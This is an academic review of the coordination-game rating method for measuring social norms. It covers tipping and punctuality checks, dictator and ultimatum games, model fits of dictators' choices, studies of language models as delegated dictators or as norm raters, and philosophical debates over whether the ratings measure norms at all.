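Some of this discrepancy probably comes from reducing each profile to a single best tip. A student who thinks people at home would find all seven tips very appropriate, including no tip at all, would have a "best" tip of 9.9 percent, the average of the seven. The full profiles make more sense. When each group rated for its own country, students born abroad were less critical than Americans of tips below 10 percent, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of larger tips, as one would expect if small tips are acceptable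 in more places and large ones are welcome everywhere.

The results for punctuality were weaker. Students rated when to arrive for a meeting in the library, from ten minutes early to 30 minutes late. Those born in the United States thought it best to arrive about four minutes early. The 20 students from countries with a reputation for lateness thought it best, in their own countries, to arrive about two minutes early, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Students from countries with a reputation for stricter punctuality did not differ detectably from the Americans.

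Krupka and colleagues based the American norm of arriving about two minutes late on a 1980 study in which students estimated when the average American would turn up for lunch with a friend. That is a descriptive norm, while the ratings are about what people should do. One of the tipping guides has the same problem, because its author asked service workers what their average tip was. Even if the task measured norms perfectly, its results could therefore differ from the recorded levels. The direction of the differences between countries is a fairer test, and the ratings clearly matched it for tipping but not for punctuality.

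The design also made differences easier to find. Every student rated the same actions for both groups in one session, which may have suggested that the answers should differ. The money can hardly have mattered, because only one of the 165 participants would receive a bonus, at $1 per match, so a rating that was certain to match was worth 0.6 cents on average. But the experiment tested the method in a way that no dictator game can, because the ratings could have contradicted the guidebooks.

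### Whose norm the ratings describe

The foreign-born students rated the same tip differently for two groups, and both ratings could be correct. The task always measures the perceived norm of the group that respondents are trying to match. Krupka and Weber's respondents had to match the people in the room, the pupils in Northern Ireland and Bogotá had to match their own school year, and the Maastricht dictators had to match other dictators.

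Many recent studies recruit raters through online panels such as Prolific, where people take part in research for pay. These raters usually have to match the ratings of the other participants in the study. They may picture those participants as the general public or as people who answer surveys for a few pounds an hour. If they expect survey-takers to be short of money and so more forgiving of a dictator who keeps it, their ratings will be lenient, even if the rest of the country is not.

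Choosing a sample that resembles the population in age, sex and politics does not fully solve this problem, because participants may not have the general population in mind when they predict one another's answers. The ratings are evidence of what participants expected one another to say. To infer what Americans consider appropriate, we must also assume that participants thought of one another as ordinary Americans and were right to do so.

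Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by naming the group in the instructions, as Krupka and colleagues did, and recruiting people from that group to supply the answers that raters have to match. The raters also need to be familiar with the group. The foreign-born students could rate tips as Americans did because they lived among Americans. Londoners who had to match the answers of villagers in Kenya might agree closely with each other but show only what Londoners imagine about Kenya.

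Even the students' home-country ratings had this weakness. The students had to match the ratings of fellow students in the United States who were born in the same country and may have picked up American habits. For 11 of the countries, the final sample contained only one student. The instructions said the researchers would use someone from the same region if nobody else was from the same country.

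### A language model in the dictator's place

Researchers can also change who acts while keeping the raters and payoffs the same. In September 2025, Niszczota and Antoniou had a representative British sample rate divisions of £10 made either by a person or by a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to which a person had delegated the decision.

A month later, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. One group judged a game between two people. For another group, a language model made the offer on a person's behalf, and for a third, a language model decided whether to accept.

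The table shows how much the average rating changed when a language model replaced a person. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after correcting for testing eleven amounts.

| Amount given or offered, out of 10 | Model divides the money (dictator game) | Person rejects a model's offer | Model rejects a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17* | −0.04 | −0.09 |
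| 4 | −0.21* | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20* | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | 0.12* | 0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | 0.15* | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.17* | −0.01 |

The largest differences in the dictator game are about as big as those between giving and taking. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people expect a language model not to be ungenerous when it alone decides. But the rating of the model's equal split also fell by 0.20, about as much as the ratings of its stingier offers, and an equal split isn't ungenerous. Participants may have objected to handing over the decision, whatever the result. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it had no group in which the dictator delegated the choice to another person. Such a group would also show whether people object to machines or to delegation in general.

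The results for the ultimatum game mostly differed from the researchers' predictions. They expected people to find it less appropriate for a model to reject an offer, but there was no significant difference overall. They also expected more approval for rejecting a model's low offers, but found it only for rejecting its generous ones. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a model being too generous with its user's money. This explanation is a little strange, because rejecting an offer of 8 out of 10 costs that user the remaining 2. The result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

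It is also unclear what norm these participants could have shared. People have had little time to form a common view about language models that divide money, so some may have matched each other's ratings by relying on a general distrust of AI. Researchers have no equivalent of a tipping guide to check the answers against. Both samples came from rich Western countries. Participants also rated offers that many models might not make. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most language models favour equal splits in games like the dictator game, although changes to the prompt can alter their choices.

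### Language models as raters

If language models can predict what people consider appropriate, researchers might use them for the ratings instead of paying respondents. The closest evidence comes from a simpler task with no list of alternative actions and no bonus. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans rate 50 cases each from 0 to 9, then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimate the average rating of every case.

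The model's estimates explained 89 percent of the variation in the group's average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 participants gave ratings as close to the group's averages. Three other models from 2025 did better than at least 96 percent of participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues argue that the tasks are comparable, since people who judge appropriateness are estimating a shared standard. But the experiment did not test how well people would predict each other if they were paid to, as they are in the rating task.

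The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, perhaps because they thought of hymns and prayers, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Two of the other three models also rated it too low. Averaging several models' answers would therefore not remove such errors.

A model can be accurate across hundreds of varied cases and still miss a small difference between two similar ones, which the rating task usually needs it to detect. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models and people responded notably differently when slight changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. Replacing "give" with "take" could be such a change. More encouragingly, QUT, an Australian university, describes a study in which GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 American experiments. *This human study did not involve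 human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people.

A model's answer can reasonably serve as a forecast of people's average rating, for example when choosing which situations to study. It can't replace respondents in measuring whether a group shares a norm, because a thousand answers from one model may agree closely only because they come from the same model. The dictator game is especially poorly suited to testing such forecasts, since a model may have learned the published ratings from its training text.

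## Whether the ratings predict what dictators do

Researchers could check ratings of tips against guidebooks, but for the dictator game the nearest thing to an outside check is what dictators do with the money. If the ratings capture a norm and dictators care about that norm, then one group's ratings should help explain another group's choices.

### Weighing money against appropriateness

To test this, Krupka and Weber use a simpler formula than Bašić and Verrina's, with no term for personal opinion. The value of an action a is

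u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a).

Here π(a) is the number of dollars the dictator ends up with, and N(a) is the action's average rating. The weight β is the value of one more dollar, and γ is the value of one more unit of appropriateness. A dictator whose γ is zero always takes as much money as possible. The recipient's payoff does not appear in the formula, so the ratings are the model's only explanation for generosity.

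To estimate the weights, Krupka and Weber use a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choices from a list. It turns the values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a₁)) + … + exp(u(a₁₁))].

In the model, dictators are more likely to choose actions with higher values, but no action is certain, which allows for influences the formula omits. For any pair of weights, the model gives the probability of each choice the dictators made. A computer searches for the pair that makes the full set of choices most probable. For the 106 dictators in the give and take versions, that pair was β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858.

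With these weights, the two most prominent choices in the give version have the following values:

- Keep $10: 0.656 × 10 + 1.858 × (−0.80) = 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07
- Split equally: 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90

The value for keeping everything is higher by about 0.18, so the model predicts that a dictator is exp(0.18), or about 1.2, times as likely to keep everything as to split equally. In the experiment, 16 dictators kept everything and eight split equally, so the model gets the order right but underestimates the difference. In the take version, the same calculation gives 4.89 for taking everything and 5.01 for leaving the money as it is, so the model predicts that slightly more dictators will leave the money. Eighteen dictators did so, and 16 took everything.

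Moving from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate" raises the rating by 2, which adds 2γ to an action's value, and each dollar adds β. A dictator with these weights would therefore forgo up to 2γ/β = $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. Nobody in the experiment faced exactly that trade. In the give version, splitting equally is rated 1.67 units higher than keeping everything. That difference is worth about $4.73, slightly less than the $5 that an equal split costs. In the take version the difference is 1.83 units, worth about $5.18, which is slightly more than the cost.

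### What the 106 dictators did

Krupka and Weber derived two predictions from the ratings without needing the weights. The first was that more dictators would choose the equal split in the take version than in the give version, because every more selfish action is rated further below the equal split in the take version. Ending up with $8, for example, is rated 1.31 units below splitting equally in the give version and 1.60 units below it in the take version.

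The second prediction was that, among dictators who keep more than half, a larger share would keep all $10 in the take version than in the give version, because taking a moderate amount is already rated so inappropriate that taking everything is rated only slightly worse. Keeping $10 instead of $8 lowers the rating by 0.36 in the give version but only 0.23 in the take version.

Fifty-two students then played the give version and 54 played the take version. Among dictators who left the recipient no more than half, 17 percent (8 of 48) chose the equal split in the give version and 37 percent (18 of 49) did in the take version. Among those who kept more than half, 40 percent kept everything in the give version and 52 percent did in the take version. Both differences were in the predicted direction.

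The evidence for the first prediction is much stronger. Krupka and Weber report p-values below 0.001 for the first prediction and of 0.03 for the second, from tests that adjust for class size and for possible similarities between dictators in the same session. Comparing the shares without these adjustments gives about 0.03 and 0.33. Such adjustments can understate the uncertainty when there are few sessions, and the reported session sizes imply no more than 13. The second prediction also depends on the small difference between the two ratings for ending up with all $10, which may come only from the limits of the scale.

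The next table compares all the choices with the model's predictions, calculated from the published weights and ratings. The figures are percentages of dictators.

| Recipient ends up with | Give version, predicted | Give version, actual | Take version, predicted | Take version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| $1 to $4 | 48 | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| $5 | 19 | 15 | 27 | 33 |
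| More than $5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The model correctly predicts the direction of each main change. Equal splits become more common, small gifts become rarer, and the share of dictators leaving nothing hardly changes. But it predicts less than half of the change in equal splits and in small gifts. It also predicts that the recipient's average will rise by 18 cents, when it actually rose by 65 cents, from $2.46 to $3.11. With only about 50 dictators in each version, chance could account for the shortfall. Still, Krupka and Weber had fitted the weights to these same choices, which favours the model in this comparison.

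### Leaving the game or taking a dollar

Krupka and Weber then repeated the analysis using dictators' choices from published experiments whose results had puzzled economists. They could do this because their raters had also judged the actions in those games.

In the game by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with the full $10. Raters gave leaving an average of −0.07, compared with −0.82 for staying and keeping everything, although the payoffs are the same. With the weights from the give and take versions, the model predicts that a dictator is about four times as likely to leave as to stay and keep everything. Most dictators who had the option left. The ratings of the other actions barely changed when the exit was available, so in the model, sharing drops because dictators have one new action that is lucrative and only slightly inappropriate.

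In List's experiment with $5 to share, the average rating of giving nothing rose from −0.75 to −0.26 when dictators could also take $1 from the recipient. This is separate evidence for List's idea about moral authority. However, the ratings may partly reflect which choices people were asked to rate, since adding a worse action can make the others look better by comparison.

The table shows the estimates for each pair of games.

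| Games | Dictators | β | γ | 2γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give and take versions | 106 | 0.656 | 1.858 | $5.66 |
| With and without an exit | 183 | 0.811 | 2.304 | $5.68 |
| With and without taking $1 | 70 | 1.456 | 1.941 | $2.67 |
| All three pairs | 359 | 0.750 | 1.856 | $4.95 |

Krupka and Weber conclude that people have a generally stable willingness to pay for appropriate behaviour, of roughly $5. The first two estimates are close even though different researchers collected the choices. The results from List's experiment fit this conclusion less well. Krupka and Weber tested whether each weight differed in that experiment and found no significant difference, but the estimates are so imprecise that the test could have missed a weight on appropriateness half as large. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the willingness-to-pay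 estimates.

The size of the stakes is a better explanation. List's dictators had $5 to share instead of $10, and $2.67 is 53 percent of $5, while $5.66 is 57 percent of $10. Perhaps dictators think in shares of the money, or perhaps the same rating expresses milder disapproval when less money is at stake. One experiment with smaller stakes can't show which is right, but it does mean that researchers can't assume people will give up $5.66 to act appropriately whatever the stakes.

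The same problem appeared when Krupka and Weber used the weights from the give and take versions to predict the other experiments. The predictions captured the main effects of the exit and of the taking option, but for the $5 games they generally overstated fair behaviour. Splitting $5 equally costs the dictator only $2.50, but under these weights acting appropriately is still worth up to $5.66. The weights also predicted the main results of the experiment with hidden payoffs, in which many dictators chose to stay ignorant. All of these results were known before the analysis, so predicting them is less impressive than forecasting new experiments would be, although the raters did not help choose which results to explain.

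### Which method's ratings fit best

Huffman and colleagues compared their five methods using the choices of the same 106 dictators. They put each method's average ratings into the same formula, estimated new weights, and calculated the Akaike information criterion, which is lower when the fit is better.

| Ratings | Fit score |
|---|---|
| Direct question about what is socially appropriate, no bonus | 417.8 |
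| Rating task, bonus | 419.6 |
| Krupka and Weber's 2013 ratings | 420.9 |
| Two-step method, no bonus | 421.3 |
| Two-step method, bonus | 421.5 |
| Guess the study's most common rating, no bonus | 422.5 |

The direct question did best, but its lead over the rating task is only 1.9 points. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than about 2 gives little reason to prefer one model to another. When the scores are converted into probabilities, the model gives the action a dictator chose a typical probability of 14.2 percent with the direct ratings, 14.1 percent with those from the rating task, and 13.9 percent with the worst set of ratings. (These are geometric means, the natural average here because the method multiplies probabilities.)

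Repeating the same method can make nearly as much difference as changing it. The two sets of ratings from the paid rating task, collected more than a decade apart, differ by 1.3 points. About 75 people rated each version under each method, so the methods could easily rank differently in another sample. These data therefore give no good reason to choose a method for its predictive power.

In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough found a result that seems to contradict this one. They compared the rating task with the two-step method and with their own method of distributing tokens, using three dictator games that differed in who held the money at the start. The rating task predicted best in a model that combines money and norms. Charness and colleagues describe the result more narrowly. They say the rating task outperformed the other two methods within that model, but for predicting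 behaviour they mention only its advantage over the token method.

The two studies are compatible, because the direct question, which narrowly predicted best in the first, was not tested in the second. Both studies tested the rating task and the two-step method, and the rating task predicted better in both, though only slightly in the first. This is some reason to prefer the rating task for predicting dictators' choices. However, neither comparison included people's private convictions, and Bašić and Verrina found that these predicted private choices better than perceived norms did.

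### What a successful prediction proves

Within a single game, even a large γ is weak evidence that dictators follow a norm, because the ratings can predict their choices for other reasons. Ratings rise as the recipient's share approaches half, so a dictator who dislikes inequality will choose actions with higher ratings without ever thinking about what others approve of. The formula has no separate term for the recipient's payoff, so this dislike of inequality shows up in γ as concern for the norm.

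Comparing the give and take versions is much more informative, because the final payoffs are identical and a fixed dislike of inequality predicts no change. Something about the actions themselves must have mattered. But all the sets of ratings that Huffman and colleagues tested predicted more equal splits in the take version, and more of the remaining dictators going all the way to $10. Because these ratings came from people answering different questions, the successful predictions cannot show which belief the ratings measure.

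Raters may be reporting what they expect dictators to do, in which case it would be no surprise that the ratings predict behaviour. Krupka and Weber reply that the ratings would then imply that almost everyone expects an equal split, which is far from what dictators do. In the give version, the equal split had the highest rating and keeping everything had the lowest, but twice as many dictators kept everything as split the money equally. They add that the ratings alone don't track behaviour, and that the model can explain it only by also including the dictator's interest in money.

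This reply assumes that raters have a realistic idea of how dictators behave, but they could sincerely and wrongly expect most people to share equally. *Do Injunctive or Descriptive Social Norms Elicited Using Coordination Games Better Explain Social Preferences?* (Schmidt, 2019) provides evidence that people's expectations are realistic. The experiment had 328 participants in Heidelberg and Frankfurt. Half were dictators, who made ten choices between two divisions of money, such as €10 for themselves and nothing for the recipient, or €5 each. Recipients guessed what their dictators would choose. The share of guesses for each option was close to the share of dictators who chose it, and no difference remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

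The participants then did one of two matching tasks about the first option in each pair. One group rated how appropriate it was to choose that option, which is a question about an injunctive norm. The other group said how many dictators chose it, from "a small minority" to "a large majority", which is a question about a descriptive norm. Both groups could earn €10 for giving the most common answer.

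Average answers about how many dictators chose an option followed the dictators' real choices closely, but average appropriateness ratings followed them only loosely. Schmidt compared the two by eye on a graph, because verbal answers cannot be converted directly into percentages. The contrast still supports Krupka and Weber, because the two tasks should have produced similar averages if people had used appropriateness ratings to report the behaviour they expected.

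The same contrast shows why predictive power is a poor test of whether a method measures an injunctive norm, since the answers that predicted behaviour better were about something else. Those answers also predicted individual choices better. The table, calculated from Schmidt's estimates, shows how much more likely a dictator was to choose an option if their own answer about it was one step higher on the four-point scale.

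| Dictators had to match | Appropriateness | How many choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Other dictators | 11 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| Everyone in the session | 9 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

Schmidt concludes that descriptive norms matter more for behaviour, but the comparison favours them. In eight of the ten pairs, the first option paid the dictator more. People estimating how many dictators choose that option will allow for greed, but people judging how appropriate it is should not. Krupka and Weber's model adds money separately for this reason, but Schmidt's regressions did not include the payoffs. The dictators had also made their own choices before they answered, so their choices may have shaped their answers rather than the reverse. For example, someone who has just taken €10 may assume that most others did too.

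Bicchieri and Xiao provide stronger evidence that expected behaviour influences dictators. They gave dictators information that shifted their expectations towards selfishness or fairness. Schmidt reports that when what dictators expected others to do conflicted with what they expected others to approve of, only the expected behaviour had a significant effect on their choices. The rating task could still measure approval correctly, because dictators may care less about approval when they believe others ignore it.

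Raters and dictators might also respond to the same hints about what the researcher wants. Students who read about "taking" from another person may guess that the researcher disapproves, which could lead raters to judge it harshly and dictators to leave the money alone. The ratings would then predict the choices even if the students shared no norm outside the experiment. Dictators chose anonymously, so they could not earn personal approval by sharing, but they could still have wanted to do what the experiment seemed to call for. Better predictions of other laboratory games would not rule out this explanation.

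### From averages to individuals

All the predictions based on Krupka and Weber's ratings concern groups. Their model assumes every dictator has the same two weights and the same view of the norm, and treats differences between people as random.

Those differences are large. Suppose each dictator has a maximum amount of money they would give up for one unit of appropriateness, and always picks the action with the highest value. With the average ratings from the give version, anyone whose maximum is below about $6 should keep all $10, and anyone whose maximum is higher should split equally. Giving between $1 and $4 is never the best choice, because each extra dollar given adds too little appropriateness until the dictator reaches the equal split. Yet 24 of the 52 dictators gave such amounts. The fitted model can explain their choices only as random departures from the best one. These dictators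 may instead value each extra dollar less as they accumulate more, which the formula rules out by treating every dollar as equally valuable, or they may have a different idea of the norm from the average rater.

The model is poor at predicting what one person will do. It typically gives the action a dictator chose a probability of 14 percent, compared with 9 percent for a blind guess among eleven actions. Part of this is unavoidable, since any model that treats all dictators alike has to spread probability over many amounts. The predictions can help compare two versions of the game, but they are almost useless for guessing what the next student will do.

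In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, players could take a bonus that left another player with nothing, or give it up so that both kept their points. The researchers tested 75 combinations of bonus and points, each in two contexts. In the first, taking the bonus destroyed the other player's points, while in the second, it meant failing to rescue points that a lottery had destroyed. Another 75 people rated the actions and earned money for predicting the majority's answer. Across these situations, the average rating of the selfish action accounted for 77 percent of the variation in how often people chose it.

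That figure partly reflects the payoffs. A larger bonus made raters more lenient and also gave players more reason to take it, so the two averages would have moved together even if players had ignored the norm. Comparing the two contexts is cleaner because the payoffs were the same in both. Raters judged destroying points about 7 percent more harshly than not helping, and players were 2.5 percentage points less likely to destroy points than to not help. The ratings again predicted the direction of the difference in behaviour, but the difference was small.

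Choices varied far more between players than between situations. On average, players gave up the bonus in 33 percent of decisions, but some never did and others always did. Judgements and choices also seemed to follow different motives. Raters considered both the total amount of money and how badly off the poorer player would be, while only the total had a significant effect on choices. The researchers sorted people into four types: those who were always selfish, helped when it cost them little, maximised the total, or tried to avoid harm. A particular player's type can't be inferred from an average rating.

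In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016) offer a simpler account, that people play differently mainly because they differ in how much they care about following norms, not because they see different norms. In Krupka and Weber's formula, each person would have their own γ. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov developed a separate paid task to measure this sensitivity and related it to behaviour in dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. Charness and colleagues cite later evidence that some people care more about following norms and others more about who ends up with what.

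People's views of the norm matter too. In their dictator experiment on private values, D'Adda and colleagues found that giving varied more when people's expectations about others' approval were more dispersed. Averaging discards that dispersion. In Schmidt's experiment, a person's own rating was modestly related to their choice, but individual ratings can be unstable, as they were among the pupils in Belfast and Bogotá. A researcher who wants to explain one person's choice would do better to measure both how that person sees the norm and how much they care about it, and to ask more than once.

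## Whether the task measures a norm at all

The ratings could predict dictators' choices and still measure something other than a norm. Construct validity is the degree to which a procedure measures what researchers say it measures. Under the psychologist Denny Borsboom's demanding definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By this standard, the ratings measure a norm only if people already have one about dividing the money when they read the question, and would answer differently if that norm were different.

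### The thermometer problem

Philosophers of science call the task of linking a procedure to a concept the problem of coordination. The task was hard with early thermometers because two filled with different liquids could give the same reading at two fixed points and different readings in between. Deciding which was right required knowing the true temperature, which nobody could know without a thermometer. Norm researchers face the same difficulty when two methods give different results, as the paid rating task and the unpaid question did for the gap between giving and taking.

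Besides refining the concept and the instruments in turn, scientists could compare instruments that work on different principles. For example, before using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated, a researcher can check it against a gas thermometer that keeps the gas at a constant volume. Without that check the test would seem circular, because the mercury thermometer relies on expansion. The gas thermometer doesn't, so it can serve as a separate check.

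Most comparisons between the rating task and other methods don't provide this kind of check, because the two-step method, the token methods and the unpaid question also ask people to judge actions or to predict such judgements. If people make up an answer when they read about an unfamiliar game, they may do so under all of these methods. Records that people made for other purposes, such as guidebooks to tipping, come closer to providing this check.

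### A questionnaire about one game

Jiménez-Buedo argues that it is an overstatement to describe research like Krupka and Weber's as measuring social norms. The argument has three premises:

1. The ratings come from a questionnaire, not from behaviour in the dictator game.
2. The questionnaire asks for very local beliefs about what is appropriate in one particular game, not for people's views of fairness in general.
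3. Comparing these beliefs with behaviour is informative, but it is not a way of measuring a norm.

Jiménez-Buedo argues by analogy that a researcher could ask people about their political preferences and compare the answers with what they give as dictators, but this would not make the dictator game a measure of political preferences.

A defender of the rating task can accept that the ratings come from a questionnaire, since Krupka and Weber wanted evidence about norms that did not come from behaviour. The analogy also does little to weaken the task, because the questionnaire might measure political preferences well even though the dictator game would not. Jiménez-Buedo concludes that such research does not measure norms, "at least not through the dictator game", which allows for the possibility that the questionnaire measures them.

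A defender of the task can also accept that comparing beliefs with behaviour is not a measurement, because the comparison only tests ratings that researchers have already collected. Jiménez-Buedo says this test shows that individuals act in line with their own beliefs, which is slightly inaccurate because the data link one group's average ratings with another group's choices.

The premise about local beliefs has more serious consequences. If it is true, someone who rates keeping $8 as inappropriate has told the researcher nothing about splitting a restaurant bill or an inheritance. Krupka and Weber defined what they wanted to measure, unlike researchers who call any gift "generosity" without defining it. But their definition covers only the actions available in one situation, not how the norm there relates to norms elsewhere. A defender of the task who accepts the premise can still claim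 that it measures the norm for this game, but not that it measures a society's norm of fairness.

Jiménez-Buedo discusses an ultimatum game that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers often offered as little as 20 percent, and responders almost never refused. Henrich's surveys and fieldwork suggested that the Machiguenga saw the game as fun and a low offer as bad luck, though a researcher who looked only at the offers might have concluded that they cared little about norms. A rating task could have helped, because participants would have directly rated how appropriate each offer was. But if they had rated low offers as acceptable, Henrich would still have needed the fieldwork to find out whether they accept unequal sharing in general or just did not see the game as sharing.

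### What Bicchieri's definition adds

Bicchieri defines a norm as a rule that people prefer to follow only if they expect enough others to follow it and to think that one should, so a shared judgement is not enough. She brushes her teeth whatever other people do, so that habit is not a norm. But she would not ask for a salary that reflected her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. The table applies the definition to a rule that dictators should give half.

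| Part of the definition | What a person with the norm might say | Do the ratings record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation about behaviour | "Most dictators give half" | No |
| Expectation about approval | "Most people think dictators should give half" | Yes, if respondents use it to match |
| Conditional preference | "I would give half if I believed both of these things, but otherwise I would keep more" | No |

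The missing preference matters most. In a set of teaching slides, Bicchieri explains that when most people in a community expect the others to condemn something, there is probably a norm, but they may just happen to share a moral rule. To tell the difference, she suggests asking people what they would do if others behaved or thought differently. In her example, villagers imagine that either 10 or 90 percent of their community defecates in the open, and that either 10 or 90 percent calls this wrong. A researcher could ask dictators what they would give under the same four combinations, with percentages for how many others give and how many call not giving wrong. Someone who would give $5 in all four cases is following a conviction, but might rate every action exactly as a person who gives only when others do would rate it.

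Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment comes close to testing this with real money, because it changed what dictators expected. *Normative expectations and subjective beliefs* (Wang, 2022) reports that 52 percent of dictators shared about equally after reading that 60 percent of earlier dictators had done so, compared with 33 percent of those who read that 60 percent had kept nearly everything they could. When the messages were about what earlier dictators thought one should do, the figures were 48 and 21 percent. So some dictators' sharing depends on what they expect, but a fifth to a third shared about equally even after reading a selfish message. The messages about opinions also changed what dictators expected others to do, so the experiment can't fully separate the two kinds of expectation.

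Krupka and Weber can reply that they never adopted Bicchieri's definition. They define a norm as a collective perception, which can exist whatever people prefer to do. Wang objects that the task doesn't fully measure even this kind of norm, which includes both what people consider right and their expectation that others know they agree. Respondents tick only one box for each choice, so the task can't record the two separately. Wang also says the task captures only what people themselves consider right, but this goes too far, because the bonus rewards respondents for predicting others' answers.

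### Beliefs that may not exist until someone asks

Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, reject the assumption, which researchers usually make, that people already hold definite beliefs about a norm that researchers can elicit with a good question. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treated beliefs and preferences as descriptions that people give of one another, and of themselves, to make sense of what they do. On this view, people put together a coherent account of their reasons when someone asks for it, and they may not have one if nobody has ever asked.

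Ross and Wang's example is a student who drinks heavily because everyone else seems to. She may have no opinion about whether students *ought* to drink heavily. She could answer a survey question about it, but she might form an opinion only while answering.

Ross and Wang also criticise surveys for questioning people outside their normal social settings. Many people express one view among close associates and another in public, as some supporters of the radical right did in restricted online forums before they spoke openly. Ross and Wang therefore see a "private" opinion as one expressed to a smaller audience. This makes ratings harder to compare with private opinion, because a respondent alone at a screen may have either close associates or the public in mind.

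Ross and Wang do not discuss the rating task, but their argument applies to it. The bonus gives respondents something definite to predict, which is the rating that most people in the room ticked, even though there may be no fact about what those people thought of dictators before the session.

However, their view also partly supports the method. If having a belief is largely a matter of being disposed to respond in certain ways, then people who would condemn keeping $8 whenever the subject came up already believe it is wrong, even if they have never thought about it. It then matters whether they would give the same answer in other settings and to other audiences, which a single session can't show.

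### A situation without a custom

The dictator game is a hard case for the rating task because it has no close counterpart in ordinary life. Few respondents will have seen anyone praised or criticised for how they divided an experimenter's money. Respondents may work out an answer from general rules of fairness when they read the question.

Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, shows how they could do this. In this theory, people judge an action by asking how well off they would be if everyone chose it. Either player could have become the dictator, so if every dictator gave x of the $10, a person would have an equal chance of ending up with 10 − x or x. The value of the action is therefore

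½v(10 − x) + ½v(x),

where v is the value of an amount of money and each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The result is highest when x is 5, so the equal split comes out best without any custom to recommend it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, start from a different principle, in which the best outcome is the one that causes the least total dissatisfaction over better outcomes that players have missed.

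Juan-Bartroli tested the first theory on ratings from Krupka and Weber's task in several games. The theory explained why ratings change when dictators can also take money, or when the recipient has earned the money. It did not explain why participants still rated the equal split highest when the dictator had done more of the work, or why they approved of paying into a common pot even when this left the group worse off. Participants seem to have applied familiar rules, such as "share equally" and "contribute", rather than making the calculation the theory requires.

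The formula also fits the original ratings poorly in two ways. It makes giving $2 and giving $8 equally appropriate, but Krupka and Weber's averages were −0.44 and 0.32. And if the values run from −1 for giving nothing to 1 for the equal split, the step from $4 to $5 can add at most 0.4, because each step has to be smaller than the one before, but in the actual ratings it adds 0.73. Respondents treat the equal split as special, perhaps because of a familiar rule or because it is in the middle of the list.

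Adam Smith's moral theory can explain the more favourable ratings of generous gifts. In *Applying Adam Smith's Theory of Moral Sentiments to elicited social norms*, Serdarevic and Tjøtta (2022) describe raters as Smith's spectators, who imagine themselves in the place of the people involved. Smith thought that spectators forgive too much kindness more readily than too little. But this tendency is so general that it would affect the ratings whether or not people had a norm about dictators.

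Respondents may also borrow a norm from a familiar situation, which falls between following a custom and reasoning from scratch. Bicchieri describes how people in a new situation recall similar ones and apply the norm from those. One respondent might think of sharing a windfall with a friend, and another of giving to charity. Serdarevic and Tjøtta quote earlier researchers with the same idea, who wrote that "individuals import social norms from outside the lab".

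The contrast between giving and taking supports this account. Juan-Bartroli's formula depends on the final amounts, as does Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's principle in its basic form. Those amounts are the same in both versions of the game, so neither explains why respondents judge taking more harshly. A familiar rule against taking what someone else already has would explain it. If so, the ratings do reflect a norm that existed before the experiment, but it is a norm against taking things from people, which respondents have extended to an unusual game.

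### Agreement about an unfamiliar case

Krupka and Weber defend the method on the grounds that respondents regularly agree, and that their shared ratings vary with the action and the situation in ways that match intuition. Later studies strengthen this defence. An online sample of Americans gave average ratings close to the originals a decade later, and Erkut and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Netherlands among dictators, recipients and onlookers. If respondents had each invented an answer, people on two continents would be unlikely to have produced such similar ratings, and separate samples would be unlikely to have judged the same choices more harshly when giving turned into taking.

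This is a strong reply to the claim that the answers are arbitrary, and it weakens the objection that the game is too unfamiliar to have a norm. English speakers will agree that the plural of the invented noun "blick" is "blicks", though they have never seen the word. Their agreement is good evidence of a shared rule, and the ratings may likewise be evidence of a shared rule about how to divide money.

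But people can also agree because they reason alike, just as they agree that 17 times 3 is 51 without caring whether others approve of the answer. Respondents who share an idea of fairness would give stable ratings, and would change them together when the situation changed, even if nobody's behaviour depended on what others expected. The match between the ratings and the researchers' intuitions adds little evidence of a norm, because the researchers come from much the same culture as their respondents.

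### Telling a norm from an answer made up on the spot

To separate the two, researchers need situations in which an existing norm and an improvised judgement would lead to different results.

| Test | If people already hold a norm | If the question produces the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Let people describe a dictator's choice before they see a rating scale | Many criticise a selfish choice without prompting | Few mention right or wrong |
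| Change the order or range of the listed actions | Ratings barely change | Ratings follow the layout |
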